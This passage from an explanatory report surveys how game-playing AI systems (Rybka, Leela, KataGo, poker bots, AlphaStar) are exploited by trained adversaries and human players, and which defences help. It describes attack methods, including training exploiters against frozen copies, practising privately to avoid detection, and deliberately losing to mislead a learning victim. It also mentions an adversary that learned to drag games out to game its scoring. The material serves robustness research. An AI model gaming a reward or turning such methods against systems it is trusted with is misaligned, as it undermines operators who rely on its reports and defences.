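|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting until the draw | 0 | Draw |
| Give up a pawn and play on | +3 | Equal at best, possibly lost |

The engine gives up the pawn, which would be the right choice if its score were accurate. An opponent who knows the score is wrong can wait for the engine to damage its own position.

Zappa's team exploited Rybka's avoidance of fifty-move draws in a 2007 match between the two engines. Doggers, who was standing beside the board, reports in *What a way to win* that Rybka's operator offered a draw at around move 100 of the fourth game. Zappa had a solid fortress but no winning chances. Its operator declined because he knew that Rybka would soon sacrifice a pawn to avoid the fifty-move draw. Rybka did so, and Zappa eventually won the game. Zappa won the match 5.5–4.5, so a draw in that game would have tied the match.

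Some engines also have a "contempt" setting, which makes them score a draw as worse than an equal position. This helps them keep playing for a win against weaker opponents, but it can also lead them to take more risks in positions they can't win.

### How Nakamura beat Rybka in 271 moves

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used the same weakness in 2008, in an online game against Rybka, then the top engine. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, watched it live and describes how it went:

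1. **Closing the position.** Rybka started with the Grob, a poor opening, but Nakamura made no attempt to punish it. He let Rybka push its pawns forward and gain space until the pawns had blocked the whole board.
2. **Giving up material.** Nakamura twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka accepted and was now well ahead by a normal count. But rooks need open lines to be useful, and the board had none.
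3. **Waiting.** Rybka couldn't find a way through, and the fifty-move draw came closer.
4. **The pawn move.** Rybka opened the position with a pawn move, the only way to avoid the draw. Copeland calls this a serious error.
5. **Winning.** By now Rybka had very little time left, and it missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, turned most of his pawns into bishops instead of the far stronger queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

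Rybka overvalued its space and its rooks, so it rated its position as better than a draw, and then it ruined that position. As in the ring attack on KataGo, the engine's high evaluation of its position kept it from choosing a safe alternative that was available for a long time.

The time limit also helped Nakamura. Three minutes over 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move. He could shuffle his pieces quickly while the board was blocked, and Rybka had little time to calculate once the board opened up. The game therefore doesn't show that the method would have worked in a slow game.

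Nakamura was also one of the world's best blitz players, unlike KataGo's novice-level adversary. Even so, a grandmaster playing normally did poorly against Rybka. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports that Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2,705, played two ordinary games against a slightly modified Rybka 3, with 90 minutes a side plus 30 seconds a move. He had White, which moves first, in both games, losing one and drawing the other.

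### Repeating a won game

Engines traditionally began a game by following an opening book, a stored list of moves and replies. If the book and the engine always chose the same moves in the same positions, an opponent who had won once could replay the winning moves without understanding why they worked. Developers can prevent this by making the engine choose at random between good openings or avoid lines in which it has lost. An engine that runs on several processor cores may also vary its moves because of small timing differences.

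Copeland, who warns that his memory is a little shaky, recalls that Nakamura and other masters first learned to draw against the engine by closing the position. They then found ways to win through trial and error, as the engine repeated strategic mistakes from earlier games. His account is evidence that the engine had a recurring weakness, but not that whole games were replayed move by move. A recurring weakness is more useful to an opponent than a repeatable game because it can survive a change of opening.

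### When these methods stopped working

Nakamura may have tried the fifty-move trick again in 2014, this time against Stockfish and with Rybka's help. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* reports that he closed the position in the second game, apparently shutting down every line of attack. But on move 115 he pushed a pawn himself, because Rybka's analysis suggested that Stockfish was preparing to break through. This left holes around his king. He couldn't build a fortress and resigned on move 147.

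One game doesn't prove that Stockfish was immune, especially since Nakamura opened the position himself. But by then grandmasters had little hope of beating such engines. A grandmaster preparing for a similar match wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, would have no chance in a four- or five-game match against a top engine on decent hardware.

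Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) report in *Diversifying AI* that successful anti-computer games became rarer as engines improved. They mention one recent exception, in which Nakamura used similar tactics to draw against Mittens, a Chess.com bot.

| Engine | Opponent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz 7, 2002 | Kramnik | Eight-game match | 4–4, with two wins by slow play |
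| Rybka, 2007 | Zappa | Match between engines | Zappa won game 4 after declining a draw |
| Rybka, 2008 | Nakamura | Three-minute game | Nakamura won |
| Rybka 3 | Milov | Two slow games | One draw, one loss for Milov |
| Stockfish, 2014 | Nakamura with Rybka | Closed position in game 2 | Stockfish won |
| Mittens | Nakamura | Closed position | Draw |

None of these results is a win by an unaided human against Stockfish 18 or a current version of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods. Stockfish's developers say in their announcement of version 18 that it is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. This claim is about ordinary play, in which KataGo was also superhuman when it lost to the ring attack.

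The announcement also addresses Stockfish's old weaknesses. The engine now adjusts its scores during a search according to patterns found in that search, and the developers say this and other changes help it detect stalemates and evaluate fortresses "significantly better". They give no figures for fortresses and don't claim that it always judges them correctly.

### Fortresses that AlphaZero couldn't judge

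Zahavy and colleagues tested a version of AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar positions, many of which players had composed to trick computers. They call this collection the Penrose set, after the physicist Roger Penrose, who published a famous example. In his position, Black has an enormous lead in material, but White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of the set with a million simulations per position. The researchers then let it start self-play games from these positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96.23%. It reached 100% when they also varied the count towards the fifty-move draw in the starting positions.

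The training carried over better to new positions that were similar to the ones AlphaZero had trained on. AlphaZero solved 88.24% when the researchers trained it on part of the set and tested it on the rest, but only 11.76% when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another. KataGo's training on rings was limited in the same way.

These experiments used a smaller, faster form of training that produced a weaker player than the full AlphaZero, so the exact percentages don't apply to current engines. Zahavy and colleagues also describe a 2021 study of Leela by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who took known fortresses and added or removed pieces. Even the best Leela network he tried failed to solve all of them after a million simulations. Sometimes it found the right move but evaluated the position incorrectly.

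Some developers have modified engines to handle such positions. Crystal, an engine based on Stockfish, includes code to detect fortresses and skips fewer moves that look bad than Stockfish does.

### Automatic searches for mistakes

Researchers can find misjudged positions without knowing the correct evaluation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for cases where Leela gave different scores to positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating a board without pawns doesn't change the position's value if castling is no longer possible, and neither does playing the only legal move.

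Leela's scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than a given amount when Leela searched 400 positions, or nodes, for each evaluation:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
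| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The pawnless positions were random arrangements of pieces, while the others came from a database of real games. Large errors were rare in both sets, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120.

In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because White could now give checkmate. The rook move was a blunder, whereas many of the other inconsistencies show only that one of two scores must be wrong.

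Searching eight times as many nodes cut the number of inconsistencies only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest inconsistencies. Against Leela at 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. They also found inconsistencies in both the neural-network version of Stockfish and an older version with a hand-written formula.

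Timbers and colleagues tried to train an adversary in chess using the method that had worked against their AlphaZero replica in Go. The adversary learned to exploit a chess program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think it failed against the later versions because it never found an initial way to win, and so had no successes to learn from.

The chess program that resisted the attack was weak. It could beat Stockfish at level 5, a reduced strength setting, but nothing stronger, so the attack's failure doesn't show that superhuman chess engines are safe. The attack may have failed because the adversary needed to train against an easier opponent first, as in the KataGo curriculum. The chess program's early version, which was exploitable, might have served as that opponent.

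### Reaching a misjudged position

An opponent can exploit a position that an engine misjudges only if the position can be reached in a real game and the misjudgement leads the engine to a move that changes the result. Penrose's position fails the first condition because no sensible game would produce it. Many fortresses fail the second because the engine may score a draw as a win for a hundred moves and still draw.

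A player who trusts an engine can sometimes enter a position that the engine has misjudged, which gives the opponent a chance to exploit the error. Zahavy and colleagues give an example from the 2004 world championship match between Kramnik and Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine initially scored as winning for him. Leko let his own engine search longer, found a checkmating attack, and won the game. Modern engines solve that position easily, but a shallow search can still cause such mistakes.

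The ring attack on KataGo meets both criteria. In their reviews of related work, published in 2023 and 2024, Fluri et al., Zahavy et al. and Tseng et al. discuss the attacks on Go programs but mention no equivalent against a superhuman chess engine.

### Why chess may differ from Go

Zahavy and colleagues suggest that sophisticated ways of choosing training opponents may have given them little benefit because chess is transitive, meaning that a stronger player reliably beats a weaker one. Researchers had expected something similar of Go at high levels of skill, but Wang and colleagues found players that beat one another in a circle.

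Search probably protects chess engines more than it protects KataGo, which often detects danger to a ring of stones too late. Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and many mistakes in chess lead to a capture or checkmate within a few moves. This advantage is smaller for Leela, which, like KataGo, uses a neural network to guide which moves it searches.

*Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela and Stockfish on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position with a hidden forced checkmate. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding it, spending 92.5% of them on a tempting capture and 7.4% on the correct first move, a knight check. Stockfish found the checkmate, though in one test it had to search around 500 million positions. If search is the main reason chess engines are hard to exploit, Leela should be an easier target than Stockfish.

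Draws make an exploit harder to find and less rewarding. An engine that misjudges a winning position may still draw, whereas in Go with a komi of 6.5 every game has a winner. Nakamura beat Rybka only because the engine played to avoid a draw. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, an adversary that drew every game against an engine would show no exploitability by the usual definition, even if the adversary lost to beginners. That would still be a remarkable discovery, but a search that counted only wins would miss it.

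Varied training is a less convincing explanation. Stockfish's networks learn from over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, but even a set that large can contain very few fortresses. Stockfish may also learn some of Leela's errors from those evaluations, so an exploit developed against Leela might partly work against Stockfish.

The lack of a known exploit may also reflect how little effort has gone into finding one. KataGo's flaws went unnoticed for about three years. Timbers and colleagues' experiments ran for about a day, while the ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Leela's networks are public, so attackers already have the materials for a more serious attempt. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) trains a chess program that plays without search, using a frozen copy of one of these networks as the starting point and reference opponent. An attacker could begin by attacking the same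 network without search, then increase its search in stages, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

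## Do other training methods produce programs that are harder to exploit?

KataGo and OpenAI Five learned mainly by self-play, which left weaknesses in both. Other methods are designed more directly to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In one form of poker, researchers have come so close to such a strategy that even a perfect opponent would gain almost nothing against it. For larger games, there are good arguments for these methods but few measurements of how exploitable the resulting programs are, because a strong record against people doesn't show how a program would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

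### Learning from regret in poker

A poker player who bets only with strong hands gives those hands away, so good play involves betting with some weak hands too, in the right proportions. The most common way for a program to find those proportions is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself repeatedly. After each round, it works out how much better or worse each action would have done than its current strategy, at every decision it could face. The running total $R^T(a)$ is the regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds, and the program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

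$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(b),\,0)}.$$

Suppose that at one decision, raising has a regret of 6, calling has 2 and folding has −3. In the next round, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, even if the latest strategy keeps cycling.

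Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, applied CFR+, a faster version of CFR, to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so the program can return to an action that has done badly as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and produced a program called Cepheus. A best response would win only 0.986 mbb per hand from Cepheus. One mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

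Bowling and colleagues consider the game essentially solved because nobody could detect so small a weakness by playing. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the margin of error on the lifetime average would be

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.001 \text{ big blinds} = 1 \text{ mbb}.$$

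Even a player with the perfect counter-strategy would have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime behind.

The researchers could also calculate the exact exploitability of older programs and compare it with how those programs did against Cepheus:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
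| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did about as well against Cepheus as Polaris 2008 did, but was almost twice as exploitable. Polaris 2008 had narrowly beaten professionals, yet a best response would have won 235 mbb per hand against it, and professionals consider 50 a good margin. Cepheus isn't designed to exploit its opponents' mistakes, so it wins little even from opponents with serious flaws.

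CFR+ can't do the same for Go because it has to work through the whole game tree. That was possible for the roughly $10^{13}$ decision points in limit hold'em, but Go has far too many.

### A simple exploiter against strong poker programs

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points to more than $10^{160}$, so the best programs of the mid-2010s simplified the game. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, solved the smaller game with a version of CFR, and translated the solution back to the real one.

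Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested these programs with an exploiter called local best response. The exploiter can look up how often the program would take each action with any hand, which is similar to the grey-box access used against KataGo. It plays as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
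2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. It estimates the value of each available bet, on the assumption that nobody will bet again.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

If there is no bet to match, the value of betting $a$ into a pot of $P$ is

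$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)a\,],$$

where $f$ is the chance that the program folds and $w$ is the exploiter's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the exploiter has a 40% chance of winning if nobody bets, so that checking is worth 4. If it bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and the exploiter wins 30% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth 5.6, so the exploiter bluffs.

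This exploiter plans only one action ahead, but it won heavily. The table shows the most it won from each program, which is a lower bound on what a best response would win:

| Program | Exploiter's winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

A player who folded every hand would lose only 750. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They lost an average of 12 and 17, respectively, to the programs above them, so there was almost no sign of the problem in the competition results.

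Grouping hands caused much of the loss. The exploiter won its 4,789 mbb per hand against Hyperborean 2014 using only bet sizes that the program had allowed for, so errors in translating unfamiliar bets can't explain the result. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had solved a game with very few bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, the exploiter lost 536 mbb per hand, even though an exact best response within the same limits would have won 90. Without that exact figure, the loss would have looked like evidence that the program was safe. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, the exploiter won 2,403.

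*DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that avoids translating bets by recalculating its strategy from the actual situation before each action. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of play beyond that point. The program won 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Local best response lost more than 350 mbb per hand against DeepStack.

That is a large improvement on the earlier programs, but DeepStack's true exploitability is unknown. In theory, the method comes close to an equilibrium if the network is accurate and the program computes for long enough. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when looking ahead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

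### Adding best responses to a growing set

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method for games too large to solve directly, which they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It builds up a set of frozen strategies for each player:

1. Play the frozen strategies against one another and record the average results in a table.
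2. Treat the table as a small game and calculate how often each player should use each strategy. An equilibrium of this small game is one possible choice.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new strategy against the opponent's mixture.
4. Freeze the new strategy, add it to the set and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting with only rock, the loop goes as follows:

| Frozen strategies | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
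|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains |

PSRO keeps the old strategies in the mixture, so it stops at the equilibrium instead of going back to rock.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, this loop always ends at an equilibrium if the best responses and equilibria are computed exactly, though it may have to add every possible strategy first, as it does here. PSRO uses trained approximations instead, so the mixture can remain vulnerable to an exploit that training fails to find.

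Lanctot and colleagues also warn that training only against equilibrium opponents gives a program no practice in situations those opponents avoid, much as self-play gave KataGo too little practice with rings. To prevent this, they give every frozen strategy at least a small share of the training games.

Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo resemble this loop, but they did not use a calculated mixture of opponents. If each best response took as much compute as their average attack, a hundred would take 56,800 GPU-days. That is about twice the total compute that went into the experiment's final network, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough.

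### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

DeepMind built a search for exploits into the training of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a league of three kinds of program, all of which began by imitating human games:

- **Main agents** train against themselves and against frozen copies of every kind of program in the league.
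- **Main exploiters** train only against the main agents.
- **League exploiters** train against all the frozen copies, which pushes them towards weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Each program periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter can then return to its starting point and look for another weakness. The main agents keep training against the frozen exploiters, so they are less likely to forget a defence.

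*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the finished AlphaStar program was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That rating comes from online games against people, so it shows that AlphaStar was strong, but not how often a new adversary could beat a frozen copy.

Later work suggests that the league's exploiters missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters each given a particular goal were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. A league can only train its main agents to resist attacks that its exploiters find, so better exploiters should help, but they can't guarantee that no weaknesses remain.

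League training requires so much computing power that independent tests are difficult. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used a smaller league for StarCraft II, with one main agent and four exploiters. Its system generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

### Testing a population against new adversaries

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a simpler defence in two small games. They trained a program against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, froze the program, and then trained new adversaries to beat it.

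In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Every victim trained for 25 million timesteps. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to get ahead of victims trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to get ahead of victims trained with 80 opponents. Each of those opponents trained for as long as the victim did, so this defence took 81 times as much training as the victim alone.

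Adversaries that kept training for up to 50 million timesteps eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million timesteps, apparently because its training was unstable. By the end, self-play looked more robust. The comparison therefore depends on how long the attacker trains. Czempin and Gleave suggest that population training may be most useful when the defender can limit how many games an attacker plays.

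In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other must work it out by watching. Adversaries had no success until the researchers let the players send each other messages, which had no effect on the game and which a perfect player would ignore. Adversaries then exploited the self-play victims. They exploited population-trained victims only after training for at least as long as the victims had, and even with twice as much training as the victims, the attack was not very strong.

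In Simple Push, training against two opponents worked as well as training against 16. The researchers suspect that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Go would probably need many more than two, since training against nine successive adversaries wasn't enough for KataGo.

### Stratego and Fog of War chess

DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. Its training modifies the rewards in self-play so that learning moves towards an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform without using search. Like AlphaStar's ranking, this measures how strong the program is, not how easily it can be exploited.

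*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) combines equilibrium methods with search. Its program, Obscuro, plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Before each move, Obscuro samples a few hundred positions that fit what it has observed. It builds a small game from them and uses an algorithm related to CFR to approximate an equilibrium while extending the search.

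Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and beat the top-ranked human 16–4. That player had a night to analyse the first ten games before playing the other ten, a much smaller chance to prepare than the public had against OpenAI's Dota 2 programs.

The match results don't establish an upper limit on how much a trained adversary could win against Obscuro. To keep the small game manageable, the program leaves out positions that are unlikely to matter, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this isn't always sound in theory. Obscuro also relies on the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions, so it could inherit some of Stockfish's errors.

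### Adversaries in cooperative games

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended adversarial training to games in which players can gain by working together. In these games, an adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score can do so by refusing to cooperate, which teaches the partner nothing.

Rational policy gradient, a training method, requires the adversary's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy its partner might use. In one example, two players have to coordinate, but one of them also has an action that takes a point from both whatever the other does. An ordinary adversary always picks that action. Rational policy gradient rules it out because it is never a best response, so the adversary has to look for a rational strategy that the program handles badly. The program learns to choose each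 of its two actions half the time, which guarantees it an average score of 0.5 against any rational partner.

The researchers confirm that in zero-sum games, such as Go, chess and two-player poker, their version of adversarial training is identical to the ordinary one. The strategy that hurts the victim most in these games is already a best response to the victim, so it always meets the method's extra requirement.

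### Playing at random and updating under attack

A defender can also make a program harder to study without improving any single version of it. One way is to choose at random among several programs before each game. Suppose program $\pi_i$ plays with probability $p_i$, and $W(\sigma,\pi_i)$ is how often adversary $\sigma$ beats it. Then

$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_i p_i\,W(\sigma,\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\,\max_{\sigma} W(\sigma,\pi_i).$$

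The best single attack on a mixture of programs can't win more often than the average of the best attacks on its members. If an adversary wins 90% of games against one of three equally likely programs and 10% against each of the others, it wins 37% overall. But a mixture gives little protection if its programs share a flaw, and all the strong Go programs tested so far have misjudged rings. An attacker can also train against the mixture, which is as easy to learn from as a single fixed program if the odds of facing each member stay the same. If the programs play differently in the opening, the adversary may learn to recognise which one it is facing.

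Choosing moves at random within a game has similar limits, and it can make a program weaker. In poker and Fog of War chess, some randomness is necessary to hide information. But Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that randomizing is safe. In a 1,000-game match, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomized more freely. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would never need to choose at random. An imperfect player might still disrupt a long trap with random choices, but it would sometimes have to play a move it rated as worse.

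If developers keep updating a program during an attack, as OpenAI did almost daily with its Dota 2 bot in 2017, the attacker no longer has a frozen copy to target. But the updates have to change the flaw. Tseng and colleagues trained their continuous-adversary against successively newer KataGo networks, and it still won most of its games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers weren't responding to that adversary at the time. A program that learned from each of the adversary's wins would be much harder to keep up with, although an attacker could try to mislead it by losing on purpose.

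Czempin and Gleave point out that limiting the number of games can also slow an attacker down. The original cyclic-adversary trained for about a million games, which would take almost three years at 1,000 games a day. A limit is little help if the attacker can practise on a similar public program, or if people can find the exploit in a few thousand games, as they did in Dota 2.

### Which methods have faced a new adversary

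Among superhuman programs, the best tests of a defence against newly trained adversaries are still those on KataGo, and each hardened network tested lost many games. Cepheus passed a stricter test, an exact calculation that covers every possible adversary. DeepStack's published test used local best response, which calculates its moves by a fixed rule and doesn't learn. Czempin and Gleave trained new adversaries, but in games with no established superhuman level.

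Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues attacked a Go program trained with PSRO, an AlphaStar-style league or a large population of independent opponents. They also didn't attack one that chose at random among different networks or learned from an attack while it was under way.

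## What do these exploits imply for anyone who studies a stronger opponent?

A weaker party who can study a fixed copy of a stronger opponent may find a way to beat it repeatedly. The attacks on KataGo show that this can happen even when the opponent is far better in ordinary play. But extensive study may still fail, because the opponent may have few weaknesses to find. The limit hold'em program Cepheus, for example, never changes its strategy, yet a perfect opponent would gain almost nothing against it.

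"Weaker" here refers only to skill at the game. The cyclic-adversary plays like a novice, but its makers had over 2,000 GPU-days of compute, KataGo's own training software and an archive of KataGo's earlier networks. The result may not apply to other contests if the weaker side lacks comparable resources.

### What the attackers needed

Wang and colleagues could run the victim whenever they liked, and losing a game used up only computing time. Every game had a definite winner. The victim didn't learn from the games, and legal moves alone could lead it into positions it misjudged. A challenger can do without some of these conditions more easily than others.

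A runnable copy of the opponent matters most when a program searches for the exploit, because the program plans using the opponent's replies in positions that may never occur in a game. People depend less on a copy. Pelrine worked from game records, and the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row had only online games and shared advice.

Attempts that take a lot of time or computing are a bigger obstacle for a machine than for a person, since the cyclic-adversary needed about a million training games. If each game took an hour, a million would take 114 years on one machine. A thousand machines would finish in six weeks but use the same total computing time.

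The result of a Go game is also unusually easy to learn from, because a computer can determine it without human judgement. Even so, Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that learned to drag games out, because their system scored unfinished games as they stood. Outside games, success may take months to appear or may depend on someone's opinion. An attacker who trains on a rough substitute for success may learn to satisfy the substitute instead.

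A clear result doesn't help if the attacker never wins. This probably happened when Timbers and colleagues attacked their stronger chess programs. The attackers of KataGo avoided the problem by starting with weak early versions of it. Many developers don't publish such versions of their programs.

A victim that changes between games is harder to study only if the change affects the flaw. A victim may also have a flaw that the attacker can't exploit, as was probably the case when the gift-adversary faced an older KataGo network.

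The table compares how much practice different challengers had.

| Challenger and victim | Preparation | Did the victim change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic-adversary against KataGo | About a million training games | Not in response to the adversary | Won 97% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Pelrine against a KataGo bot on KGS | Study of the adversary's game records | Probably not | Won 14 of 15 even games |
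| One team against OpenAI Five | Online games over four days, with shared advice | Almost certainly not | Ten wins in a row |
| Sumail against OpenAI's 2017 bot | A few games | Almost daily | Lost 6–0, then did better against the previous day's version |
| OG against OpenAI Five | Ideas about its weaknesses, with at most three games to try them | No | Lost 2–0 |
| Shin against KataGo | Practice against programs of similar strength | No known change | Won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without an exploit |

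These cases differ in too many ways to measure the effect of any single condition, but the repeatable wins all came from challengers who could draw on many games, whether their own or someone else's.

### When a small chance of winning is enough

A challenger who can keep trying doesn't need a high win rate. If each game is independent and the challenger wins it with probability $p$, the chance of at least one win in $n$ games is

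$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The cyclic-adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, a program it had never trained against. At that rate, the chance of at least one win in 20 games is $1 - 0.965^{20}$, or about 51%.

| Games played | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one win | 3.5% | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

This is useful only if losses do little harm. On average, the challenger loses about 28 games before the first win, so the benefit of a win has to be about 28 times the harm of a loss for the challenger to break even. A loss against a private copy uses only a little computing time, but the first loss in a knockout tournament ends the attempt.

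The 51% figure is rough because the adversary won only five games against ELF OpenGo. A true win rate of 1% would give an 18% chance of at least one win in 20 games, and a rate of 8% would give an 81% chance.

The games also have to be independent. If both sides always chose the same move in the same position, 20 attempts would be one game played 20 times. Uncertainty about whether the victim has the flaw also lowers the odds. Suppose half of the programs a challenger might face lose 7% of their games to the exploit, while the other half never lose. The average is still 3.5%, but the chance of at least one win in 20 games against a program picked at random is only 38%, because all 20 attempts fail against half of the programs.

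Failed attempts may also warn the defender. Suppose that after each loss by the challenger, there is a 10% chance that the victim's operators notice the attack and fix the flaw. Even with unlimited attempts, the challenger's chance of ever winning is then

$$\frac{0.035}{0.035 + 0.965\times 0.1} \approx 27\%.$$

A challenger would be certain to win eventually if the operators never noticed the attempts. Since operators can see live games on their own server, a challenger benefits from practising in private until the win rate is high, and only then facing the real opponent.

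### One flaw in every copy

Two copies of a frozen network contain exactly the same numbers, so they give the same output for the same position, including any misjudgment of a ring. An exploit that wins 97% of games against one copy should therefore win about 97% against any other with the same settings, and the attacker doesn't have to study each one. The cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which is about 22 per copy if it is used against 100 copies.

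A hundred human players would be harder to exploit. They may have learned from the same books, but each has played different games and made different mistakes, so a blind spot in one player is only weak evidence that the others share it.

Identical copies of a program can't catch one another's errors. Suppose three programs vote on whether a group is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the programs are identical, because they all make the same errors. An attacker who creates positions that the identical programs misjudge can make the vote wrong far more often.

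Programs that run the same network can still use it differently. A KataGo that searches ten million positions per move is harder to beat than one that searches 4,096, and a rule against early passing stops the pass attack completely. Small random differences between games can also disrupt a plan that depends on exact moves. The ring attack still works despite many of these differences because the attacker can adjust during the game.

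Sharing a network also helps the defender. Once developers have trained a repaired version, every user can install it, whereas someone would have to warn 100 human players individually. But anyone still running an old copy remains vulnerable.

Related programs only partly share a flaw. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge large rings, probably because such rings were rare in their self-play too, but they play different moves from KataGo, so a plan tuned to KataGo's replies often fails against them. Pelrine, who understood the idea and could change his moves, did much better against Leela Zero than the cyclic-adversary did. Someone attacking a program they can't run therefore gains more from knowing why an exploit works than from a record of winning moves.

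### Why more capable systems may remain beatable

Adding a little noise to a picture can make an image classifier misidentify it, and an irrelevant sentence can badly confuse a language program. KataGo, which plays better than top Go professionals in normal games, plays worse than an amateur in certain positions. It is a counterexample to the assumption, described in FAR AI's article *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), that such weaknesses will disappear once systems become capable enough.

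Go should also have been one of the easier places to build a program that resists attack. Tseng and colleagues give three reasons:

- The best programs are much further ahead of people at Go than image classifiers or language models are at their tasks. (They were writing in 2024.)
- An attacker can only choose from a limited set of legal moves, while someone attacking a chatbot can type anything.
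- One side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. In many other fields, resisting attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The defenders knew which attack they had to stop. People can recognise the ring attack and easily teach a novice to stop it, but the hardened KataGo networks still lost to new versions of it. If a program this strong remains exploitable in such a simple setting, systems that work in more open settings could be harder to secure.

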